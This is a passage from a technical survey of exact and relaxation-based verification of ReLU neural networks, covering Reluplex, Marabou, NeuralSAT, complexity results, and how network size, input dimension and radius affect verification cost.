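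| 1. pivot s_B with h1, set s_B to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | h1 should be 0 |
| 2. pivot z1 with x1, set z1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x1 is above 0.6, h2 should be 1 |
| 3. pivot x1 with x2, set x1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | h2 should be 0.2 |
| 4. set h2 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | h1 should be 1 |
| 5. pivot h1 with s_B, set h1 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | none |

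Step 2 leaves a violated bound and a broken ReLU, and the solver fixes the bound first. Katz and colleagues always corrected every out-of-bounds variable before repairing broken ReLUs, even though a ReLU repair could push other variables out of bounds again. After step 5 all bounds and both ReLUs hold, so the solver returns SAT with the adversarial example (0.6, 0.4).

Repair alone cannot prove that no adversarial example exists. At ε = 0.4, every repair in the example would violate another constraint, because h1 + h2 must reach 1 while no point in the square gives class B a score above 0.8. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU. When the count for one ReLU reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, the solver splits the problem into a case with z ≥ 0 and a case with z ≤ 0. Within each case the ReLU becomes a linear equation, h = z or h = 0. The search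 ends because the solver can split each ReLU only once along any branch. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the solver returns UNSAT. The search still takes exponential time in the worst case, and the problem is NP-complete.

The SAT engine of DPLL(T) can handle these splits. Usually, the engine assigns a state to each ReLU in advance. In a variant called splitting on demand, the theory solver triggers a case split in the engine only when one is necessary.

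### Bound tightening and conflict analysis

Reluplex can often avoid a split by deriving tighter bounds from the equations. If the bounds show that z cannot be negative, or that h must be above zero, the ReLU is active in every solution, and if they show that z cannot be positive, it is inactive.

Bound tightening settles the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.4 without any splits. An adversarial example would need h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Since h1 is at most 0.8, h2 must be at least 0.2, so the second ReLU is active. By the same argument, the first ReLU is active too. With both active, s_B = 2·x1, which is at most 0.8. This is less than the required 1, so the solver returns UNSAT. The argument works for every ε below 0.5, because each h must be at least 1 − 2ε, which is positive, and 2·x1 is at most 2ε, which is less than 1.

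The earlier bound of 1 − 4ε on the margin uses the same limits on h1 and h2 but is inconclusive at ε = 0.4. Reluplex deduces more because it also works backwards from the assumption that an adversarial example exists.

Larger networks usually still need some splits. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed the state of all the others. Because calculating bounds takes time, they tightened them using one equation after every pivot and using all the equations only once every few thousand pivots.

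The solver can also use contradictory bounds to decide how far to backtrack. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and derives a lower bound on some variable that exceeds the variable's upper bound. If the contradiction depends only on the first five splits, the solver can undo splits six through eight together without trying their other cases. In SAT and SMT solving, this is called conflict analysis.

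Most SMT solvers compute with exact fractions, but Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large query can take millions of pivots. Every 5,000 pivots, Katz and colleagues' implementation measured the accumulated rounding error and, if it exceeded 10^−6, rebuilt the current equations from the original ones. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. They acknowledge that this reduces the risk of a wrong verdict but does not remove it, so the implementation is not strictly sound, although the algorithm itself is.

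### The ACAS Xu experiments

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its five outputs score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so a verifier has to reverse the comparison it would use for a classifier that chooses the highest.

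The first experiment compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, each about whether one output could reach a given value. Every solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Type | Queries solved (of 8) | Times for solved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
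| Gurobi | linear and mixed-integer | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLUs | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly whenever it needed no case split and timed out otherwise. However, all eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison measures how well the solvers find a solution, not how well they prove robustness, which requires excluding every case.

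A second experiment, which did include proofs, covered ten properties of the advisories, some on a single network and others on up to 45. One property required that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on the remaining four. Each proof took an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits, a tiny fraction of the roughly 2 × 10^90 activation patterns. Two further properties required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks tested.

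Another query exposed a fault in one network. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network was supposed to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". Reluplex found an input for which the network output a different advisory, confirming a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations.

The local robustness queries mentioned earlier gave these results, with times in seconds:

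| Input | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 609 | SAT, 24 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 135 |
| 2 | UNSAT, 5 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 5,880 |
| 3 | UNSAT, 1 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 863 |
| 4 | UNSAT, 7 | UNSAT, 656 | SAT, 1,168 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 2 |
| 5 | UNSAT, 6 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 14,560 |

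None of the 25 queries timed out, and together they took about 9.2 hours. For every input, the proofs took longer as the ball grew, but SAT verdicts did not always. At input 4, Reluplex took almost 20 minutes to find an adversarial example at ε = 0.05 but only two seconds at ε = 0.1, perhaps because the larger ball contains more of them.

Small balls are easier to check because they fix the state of many ReLUs before the search begins. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, this is one reason Reluplex could check local robustness on networks with several hundred neurons but global robustness only on networks with a few dozen. A global query covers a much larger region and needs two copies of the network. Even the local result came from networks with only five inputs, whereas an MNIST image has 784.

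### Earlier and parallel approaches

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella made one of the first attempts to apply SMT to neural networks. Their networks used sigmoid activations, which are curved and so cannot be expressed in linear arithmetic. They replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise linear approximation and passed the result to an ordinary SMT solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. Katz and colleagues report that this approach handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

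Bastani and colleagues (2016) avoided case splits for ReLU networks by searching only a region small enough for every ReLU to keep the same state. The query is then one linear program, which is fast to solve, but the result covers only that region. In the two-ReLU example, both ReLUs are unstable in every ball around (0, 0), so no such region contains a ball around that point, however small.

Shortly before Reluplex appeared, Huang and colleagues published a method for image classifiers that reduces the ball to a finite set of points and carries the check through the network layer by layer. The method does not depend on a particular activation function. Katz and colleagues object that its UNSAT results rely on the assumption that the chosen points represent the region between them, whereas Reluplex reasons about the continuous region directly.

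Ehlers (2017) published a solver for piecewise linear networks in the same year as Reluplex. He added a linear approximation of the whole network to the query, with a triangle relaxation for each unstable ReLU. Fixing the states of a few ReLUs can then determine the states of others, much like unit propagation in a SAT solver. Reluplex also deduces states from bounds, but it works from one equation at a time, while Ehlers's approximation lets the search use constraints from all layers together.

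### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou, also an SMT-based tool, succeeded Reluplex in 2019. It accepts more kinds of activation function and network structure, and it can divide a query among several processors. It also uses the network's layered structure to derive bounds, whereas Reluplex treated the network mainly as a list of equations. The current generation, Marabou 2.0, dates from 2024. By default, Marabou alternates its SMT search with DeepPoly, a fast method that carries linear bounds on the neurons from layer to layer.

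Reluplex relied mainly on simplex, which also produced bounds as it ran. Marabou has a separate bounding step that can close a branch, or fix the states of many ReLUs, before the solver needs to search for exact values.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) returns to the standard SMT architecture with a solver called NeuralSAT. Its SAT engine chooses the states of the ReLUs. Its theory solver uses abstraction to compute a set containing every output the network could produce under the choices made so far. If no output in that set violates the property, those choices cannot lead to a counterexample, and the engine learns a clause that rules them out.

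NeuralSAT also takes restarts from SAT solving. An early split on an unhelpful ReLU can leave the solver with two subproblems nearly as hard as the original. A restart abandons the current choices but keeps the learned clauses, so the search can begin with a different ReLU and still skip the combinations those clauses rule out. Duong and colleagues describe combining clause learning with an abstraction-based theory solver as new in neural network verification.

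Another way to extend Reluplex is to apply it to only part of a network. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-Reluplex*, did this for a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. They ran the image through the convolutional layers, drew the ball around the extracted features, and verified only the fully connected layers that follow. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved robustness at a feature radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 it found a counterexample that those layers classified as a 5.

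That proof does not give a radius in pixel values, because it does not bound how far a change to the image can move the features. A SAT verdict, in turn, may come with a counterexample whose features do not correspond to any image. Xu and colleagues therefore use linear programming to work backwards from those features through the convolutional layers, and they discard the counterexample if no image produces them.

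### Reusing conflicts across radii

Searching for the robustness radius requires several queries about the same network and input, and solvers normally start each one from scratch. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* suggested in 2017 that separate runs could share the ReLU states they deduce, but warned that a ReLU with a fixed state in one region may behave differently in another. Elsaleh and colleagues later worked out when sharing is safe and added it to Marabou.

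Their rule is that a conflict remains valid if the new query covers a subset of the old one. If a combination of ReLU states permits no adversarial example in a large ball, it permits none in a smaller ball around the same input, but the reverse does not hold. In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.4, the search ruled out adversarial examples with the first ReLU inactive. This is still correct at ε = 0.3 but not at ε = 0.6, because at (0.5, −0.6) the first ReLU is inactive and class B scores 1.1. Carrying all three clauses from 0.4 up to 0.6 would make the solver return UNSAT for a ball that contains adversarial examples.

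Elsaleh and colleagues store each conflict with the query that produced it. At the start of a new query, they load only the conflicts from queries with larger radii into CaDiCaL, an ordinary SAT solver. Whenever Marabou's bounds leave a branch undecided, CaDiCaL checks the current ReLU states against the loaded conflicts. This check may show that the branch is impossible or that another ReLU must be in a particular state.

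The method was tested on 1,000 images with a fully connected MNIST classifier and a required precision of 0.001 for the radius. It cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup, and raised the number of images for which the search finished from 160 to 185. The search still timed out on more than four fifths of the images.

The order of the queries limits the benefit of reusing conflicts. After an UNSAT verdict, a bisection search tries only larger radii, so it cannot reuse the conflicts from that proof. Later queries can reuse conflicts only from queries that returned SAT, or that timed out and led to a smaller ball. The search recorded an average of 107.4 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts closed a branch or fixed a ReLU an average of only 8.2 times per image.

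Conflict reuse helped more when the solver repeatedly cut a difficult input region in half, because everything it had learned about the whole region also holds in each half. Elsaleh and colleagues took 491 such queries from the training of a neural certificate, a separate network meant to prove that a spacecraft's learned docking controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. Reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and the solver finished all 491 queries with it and 489 without it.

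### Joint bounds on a few neurons

Tightening the bounds before the first split can save more work than improving the solver's bookkeeping afterwards. DeepPoly and similar methods bound each ReLU separately. In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.4, separate upper bounds allow h1 and h2 to both be 0.8, for a total of 1.6. But because the two neurons share the same inputs, their sum never exceeds 0.8. A solver given this joint bound would return UNSAT immediately.

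Computing joint bounds, also called multi-neuron relaxations, for a whole network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose the neurons by adapting a rule that verifiers use to decide where to split, since neurons worth splitting usually have loose separate bounds. They use the method only before the search begins, because repeating it at every split would take too long, and use DeepPoly to compute later bounds.

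The experiments covered 344 robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks with several activation functions. Each query had a time limit of 235 minutes.

| First bounding step in Marabou | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 | 619 seconds |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

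The partial method solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly alone and took 17% less time on average. These averages understate its advantage because each method's average covers only the queries it solved, and the partial method's includes many on which DeepPoly timed out.

The gain varied widely between networks. For a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. For a similar network with five layers, DeepPoly alone already solved 97, and adding the joint bounds solved the other three. Many easy queries took longer with the joint bounds because DeepPoly could solve them without the extra calculation.

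## Why the cost grows with network size, input dimension and radius

Researchers who say that exact verification "does not scale" may mean that it takes longer as the network, the input dimension or the radius grows. Any one of these can increase solving time while the other two stay fixed. A larger network has more ReLUs whose states the solver may have to choose. With a higher input dimension, it takes far more small pieces to cover the ball. A larger radius lets more ReLUs switch state inside the ball and loosens the bounds on neuron values.

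### Network size

If a ball leaves n ReLUs unstable, a solver may have to check up to 2^n activation patterns, although learned conflicts and tighter bounds often rule out most of them. Complexity theory makes it almost certain that no method can always avoid exponential growth.

Verification is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer (here, SAT) has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. An NP-complete problem is among the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most theorists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP).

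Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, using the adversarial example as the certificate. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange accepted the result but found gaps in the proof. An input is a list of real numbers, and the original proof did not show that some adversarial example could be written with reasonably few digits. They instead used the activation pattern as the certificate, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked with a single linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, which also fills the gap in the original argument.

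An UNSAT verdict has no comparably short certificate known to work for every network. A proof has to exclude every activation pattern, and although one contradiction can exclude many patterns at once, a few contradictions may not be enough. If every UNSAT verdict had a short proof, every unsatisfiable Boolean formula would have one too, which most theorists doubt.

### Turning a formula into a network

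To show that verification is at least as hard as other problems in NP, one translates a problem already known to be hard into a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT, the SAT problem with three literals in each clause. Take this formula, an example from Sälzer and Lange with the variables renamed:

(p ∨ q ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ q ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬q ∨ r ∨ s)

The network has one input per variable, each between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. Each variable gets two ReLUs, which for p are

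max(0, 0.5 − p) and max(0, p − 0.5)

Their sum is the distance from p to 0.5. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when p is exactly 0 or 1, so it rewards inputs that are proper truth values. Each clause gets one ReLU, which outputs 1 if the truth values make the clause false and 0 if they make it true:

- max(0, 1 − p − q − r)
- max(0, p − q + r − 1)
- max(0, q − r − s)

Class B's score is the sum of the four distances minus the three clause penalties, and class A's score is always 2. Each distance is at most 0.5, so the four add up to at most 2. Class B can therefore tie with class A only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is false.

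| Input (p, q, r, s) | Sum of distances | Clause penalties | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.9, 1, 0) | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last input is a tie, which counts as an adversarial example. It also satisfies the formula, with q and r true and p and s false. The permitted inputs form the L_∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the network is locally robust in that ball exactly when the formula has no solution. The network for a formula with n variables and m clauses needs only 2n + m ReLUs (11 here), so a verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

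The original reduction fails to force inputs to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used the sum max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) for a small δ, and claimed that it stays between 0 and δ only when x is within δ of 0 or 1. But the sum is 0 at x = 0.5, so that value is allowed too. If every variable is 0.5, the three literals in any clause add up to 1.5, which is enough for the clause to count as true. Every formula would then appear to have a solution. A later, extended version of the Reluplex paper fixes this error, and Sälzer and Lange give a different fix.

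Depth plays no role in the example, which has a single hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, had already shown that one layer is enough for NP-hardness. Their later paper shows that the more general problem, whether some permitted input leads to an output in a specified set, stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from a set of just three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. It also stays NP-hard when no neuron has more than two inputs with non-zero weights.

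### Approximating the robustness radius

If the exact radius is too hard to compute, a guaranteed approximation might still be useful. When the true radius is r0 and a verifier proves robustness up to a smaller radius r, the approximation ratio is r0/r. A ratio of 2 means the verifier has certified half the true radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, asked whether a polynomial-time method could keep this ratio below some limit for every network, even if the limit rose slowly with the number of neurons n.

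"Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks" proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest L_1 adversarial perturbation within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. Here n is the number of neurons, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The value of ln n is about 5.7 for 300 neurons and 9.2 for 10,000.

The proof encodes the set-cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element, as a neural network. With the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the smallest cover consists of the first and last sets. Weng and colleagues give the network one input per set, all starting at 0, and raising an input to 1 means choosing that set. The output becomes positive only when every element belongs to a chosen set. Since the L_1 norm adds up the changes, the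 distance to the nearest adversarial example is roughly the size of the smallest cover, which is 2 here. (It is slightly less, because with d sets an input already counts as chosen when it exceeds 1 − 1/d.) A method that approximated this distance well would therefore also approximate the size of the smallest cover well, and other researchers had already shown that this is hard.

This argument does not carry over to the L_∞ norm, where raising all the inputs to 1 is no larger a perturbation than raising one. The constant in front of ln n also depends on how one counts neurons. The construction counts the maximum of several numbers as one neuron, while a ReLU network needs several neurons to compute it. Counting each of them makes n larger and the constant smaller, but the growth remains logarithmic.

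Approximating the largest output of a ReLU network over a region bounded by linear inequalities, such as an L_∞ ball, is NP-hard within any multiplicative factor, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Even an approximation within a very large factor has to distinguish a positive maximum from a maximum of zero or less, and making that distinction is already NP-hard.

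### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems imply that, unless P = NP, every exact verifier takes more than polynomial time on some family of networks. They do not show that trained networks belong to such a family, because the reductions build networks whose weights encode a formula or a set-cover problem, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them.

Sälzer and Lange argue that practical networks easily meet the conditions under which the problem is hard. They do easily meet the structural conditions, such as having a hidden layer or having a positive and a negative weight. But networks with one hidden layer include many easy ones as well as the 3-SAT networks, so meeting these conditions is little evidence that a particular network is hard to verify.

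Solvers that enumerated ReLU cases handled only very small networks, but Reluplex proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks after visiting a tiny fraction of their activation patterns. The approximation theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every network, but a method without one may still do well on most of the networks that people train. On small networks, the fast methods of Weng and colleagues certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact ones and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

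The theorems also don't predict how long a given network will take to verify. That time depends at least as much on the number of inputs and the size of the ball as on the number of ReLUs.

### Splitting the input

Instead of choosing ReLU states, a verifier can cut the ball into smaller boxes and bound the margin in each. The two-ReLU example shows how this works. At ε = 0.4, separate bounds on h1 and h2 over the whole square allow a total of 1.6, and a proof needs a total below 1. Now cut the square into strips, each covering a short range of x2 from b to b + w. Within a strip,

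h1 ≤ 0.4 + b + w and h2 ≤ 0.4 − b

so the total is at most 0.8 + w. Strips narrower than 0.2 are enough for a proof, and five equal strips of width 0.16 do it.

For a general radius the total is at most 2ε + w, and the number of strips rises steeply as ε approaches the robustness radius of 0.5:

| ε | Smallest margin | Strips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.499 | 0.002 | 500 |

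Choosing ReLU states takes at most four cases here, whatever the radius, but the number of strips would stay the same even if the network had a thousand more ReLUs, as long as the bounds stayed equally tight. Splitting the input is therefore attractive for networks with few inputs and many neurons.

Splitting the input region into boxes becomes impractical when there are many inputs. In the example, only x2 needs cutting. If a network needed five strips along every input, an ACAS Xu network with five inputs would require 5^5 = 3,125 boxes, while a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs would require about 10^2147. Even halving each range once would give 32 boxes for the ACAS Xu network and about 10^925 for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

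A verifier can split the ranges of only the inputs that matter most, but in an image each input usually matters very little. If a neuron's weights all have the same magnitude, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by 10% when there are five inputs, but by only 0.016% when there are 3,072. In the second case, the split replaces the original problem with two that are almost as hard.

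Checking every 8-bit input in the ball is feasible only when the input has few dimensions. With a radius of eight steps, each dimension can take 17 values. Five dimensions give 17^5 = 1,419,857 combinations, few enough to run through the network one by one, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and therefore 17^3072 combinations.

### What a fixed number of inputs makes polynomial

Few inputs also limit the number of activation patterns that can occur. Each ReLU in the first layer switches state along a flat boundary: a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, a hyperplane in general. The two lines in the two-ReLU example cut the plane into four regions, one for each pattern. A third line can cross at most three of those four regions, so three ReLUs produce at most seven patterns instead of eight. In general, n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

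1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For a single hidden layer this gives:

| ReLUs | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 638 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 1,276 | 2,369,936 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 300 | 45,151 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2.0 × 10^90 |

In the last column every pattern can occur, because there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of patterns grows only as a power of n.

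Froese and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. Inside one region of the first layer, the next layer is again a linear function of the input, so its ReLUs cut the region along further hyperplanes. The algorithm lists the regions layer by layer and solves a linear program in each final one. If the network has ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n neurons in each, the running time is

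n^((ℓ−1)·d) · poly(N)

where N is the length of the network's description and poly(N) is some fixed power of it. This is polynomial only if both the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are fixed.

Even when the number of regions grows only polynomially, there can be too many to list. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so it has at most 2,369,936^6 regions, or about 1.8 × 10^38. This is far fewer than the 2^300 activation patterns, but still far too many to check one by one. The bound is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A single layer of 300 ReLUs with five inputs could have at most 2 × 10^10 regions, yet Kuper and colleagues found in initial experiments that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for the solver than networks with a few wide ones.

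A running time such as 2^d · n, with d outside the exponent of n, would be much better than n^d. With n = 300 and d = 5, 2^d · n is 9,600, while n^d is about 2.4 × 10^12. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm keeps d out of the exponent of n in this way. Froese and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, even for one hidden layer. One of these assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables. If it holds, then for any fixed depth the exponent of n in every exact method's running time must grow at least in proportion to d, and listing the regions is essentially the best possible method.

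The 3-SAT network above could not establish this, because it needs a new input for every variable. Froese and colleagues instead used a hard graph problem that fits into few inputs. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find one node of each colour such that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has one input per colour, however many nodes there are. Each node gets a different whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The output rises by up to 1 for each input that matches the number of a node of its colour, and for each pair of inputs whose sum matches the sum for two nodes joined by an edge.

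In a graph with three nodes of different colours, numbered 1, 2 and 4, and an edge between every two, the input (1, 2, 4) matches three nodes and its pairwise sums 3, 5 and 6 match three edges, so the output is 6. Without the edge between nodes 2 and 4, the sum 6 matches nothing and the output cannot exceed 5. The output can therefore exceed 5 exactly when the graph has the required group of nodes.

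Froese and colleagues show that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. That input can encode many choices in its digits, as 407 encodes 4, 0 and 7, and each hidden layer can extract one digit for later layers to use.

A running time whose exponent grows with d is impractical for images with d = 3,072. The norm ball around an image extends in all 3,072 directions, even if natural images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. Froese and colleagues mention this common assumption as a reason to study small d, but it helps little with norm balls, which include directions that lead away from the surface. Restricting which inputs may change does help. If only five colour values can vary, the rest are constants, and d is 5 whatever the size of the image.

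### Why a larger radius costs more

The radius determines which ReLUs are unstable. For a neuron in the first layer, let z0 be the weighted sum at the centre of the ball and w the list of its weights. Over an L_∞ ball of radius ε, the sum ranges from

z0 − ε·(|w_1| + … + |w_d|) to z0 + ε·(|w_1| + … + |w_d|)

and the ReLU is unstable if this range includes both positive and negative values. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a first-layer neuron with 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01. At ε = 1/255 the sum can move by 0.12, and at ε = 8/255 by 0.96. In a layer of 100 such neurons whose values at the centre are spread evenly between −3 and 3, about 4 would be unstable at the smaller radius and about 32 at the larger. The number of patterns rises from 16 to about four billion.

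For an L_2 ball, the square root of the sum of squared weights replaces the sum of absolute weights. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, the same neuron's sum changes by at most 0.28, so fewer first-layer ReLUs are unstable than at 8/255 in L_∞.

In deeper layers, a verifier rarely has the exact range of a neuron's input, so it works with bounds that contain that range. Loose bounds can make a stable ReLU look unstable. If the two-ReLU example had a third ReLU with input 1 − h1 − h2, that input would lie between 0.2 and 1 at ε = 0.4, so the ReLU would always be active. A verifier that bounds h1 and h2 separately by 0.8 gets a range from −0.6 to 1 and may split on the ReLU unnecessarily. These errors build up through the network because each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before.

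A larger ball also makes the relaxation of each unstable ReLU less accurate. In the mixed-integer encoding of the two-ReLU example, the relaxed output of each ReLU can be as high as (z + 2ε)/2, so at z = 0 it can reach ε, although the true output is 0. Over the whole ball, the relaxed program gives a lower bound of 1 − 3ε on the margin, while separate bounds on the two ReLUs give 1 − 4ε:

| ε | Smallest margin (1 − 2ε) | Bound from the relaxed program | Bound from separate limits |
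|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 |

The bound that takes the least computation proves robustness below ε = 0.25, and the relaxed program proves it below one third. Between one third and 0.5 the network is still robust, but neither bound can prove it, so a solver that relies on them has to split the problem into cases. At 0.5 and above an adversarial example exists, and it may be easier to find in a larger ball.

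This would make queries near the robustness radius the hardest, and the ACAS Xu timings fit that pattern for the two inputs that had adversarial examples. For input 4, the slowest query was at the smallest tested radius that had an adversarial example. For input 1, it was at the largest tested radius at which the network was robust.

### Unstable ReLUs and parameter count

The number of parameters or neurons in a network is therefore a poor guide to how long a query takes unless one also knows the ball. Sälzer and Lange's certificate suggests a better measure, the number of unstable ReLUs. They point out that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, and a ReLU that is provably stable throughout the ball counts as a linear neuron. With k unstable ReLUs, a verifier needs at most 2^k linear programs. The running time is then bounded by a factor that depends only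 on k, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network, a separation that the number of inputs does not allow. A network with a million parameters and 10 unstable ReLUs needs at most 1,024 linear programs, while one with 100 ReLUs, all unstable, could need about 10^30.

Cost can differ even between networks that compute the same function. For any constant c,

max(0, z) = max(0, c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z))

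because the difference of the two inner terms is always z − c. Sälzer and Lange use the same identity with c = 0 to replace a linear neuron by two ReLUs. Suppose that z lies between 1 and 3 throughout the ball. The ReLU on the left is then always active and needs no case split. With c = 2, the two inner ReLUs on the right are both unstable, since z can fall on either side of 2. Separate relaxations of the two also allow an output of 2.5 at z = 2, where the true value is 2. Rewriting 20 neurons in this way adds 40 unstable ReLUs and leaves every score, and so the robustness radius, exactly as it was.

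Evidence from networks trained in practice also suggests that parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard verification is. In the ACAS Xu experiments, proof time on a single network rose more than 2,000-fold as the ball grew. Le and Cao's ten digit classifiers shared one architecture but differed widely in how many images the verifier could prove robust, though some of the classifiers may have been more robust.

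The number of unstable ReLUs gives only an upper bound on the work. In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.3, both are unstable, but the relaxed program needs no split. How many of the 2^k cases a verifier must visit depends on how tight its bounds are and which ReLU it splits first.

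## Relaxation and branch and bound

A lower bound above zero on the smallest margin proves local robustness, and a verifier can often compute one without fixing the state of any ReLU. If the bound it computes is zero or below, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each case separately. Tighter bounds mean fewer cases but take longer to compute.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to an affine layer Ax + b lie within δ of their midpoints c, the outputs lie within |A|δ of Ac + b, where |A| contains the absolute values of the entries of A. At a ReLU, the method applies max(0, ·) to both bounds.

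In the two-ReLU example, this gives the margin bound of 1 − 4ε from the earlier sections, which proves local robustness for ε below 0.25, half the true radius.

The calculation takes little more work than running the network twice, but it treats the neurons as independent. The margin could fall to 1 − 4ε only if both ReLUs output 2ε at once, but the first requires x2 = ε and the second requires x2 = −ε.

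### The triangle relaxation

The triangle relaxation keeps the link between a ReLU's input and its output. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. On a graph of h against z, the true values form two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three inequalities describe:

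- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

Letting the binary variable in the mixed-integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. The constraints no longer contain an "or", so finding the smallest margin is a linear program.

In the example, the third inequality becomes h ≤ (z + 2ε)/2 for both ReLUs. This gives the bound of 1 − 3ε from the previous section, which proves that there is no adversarial example for ε below 1/3.

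### CROWN and its adjustable slopes

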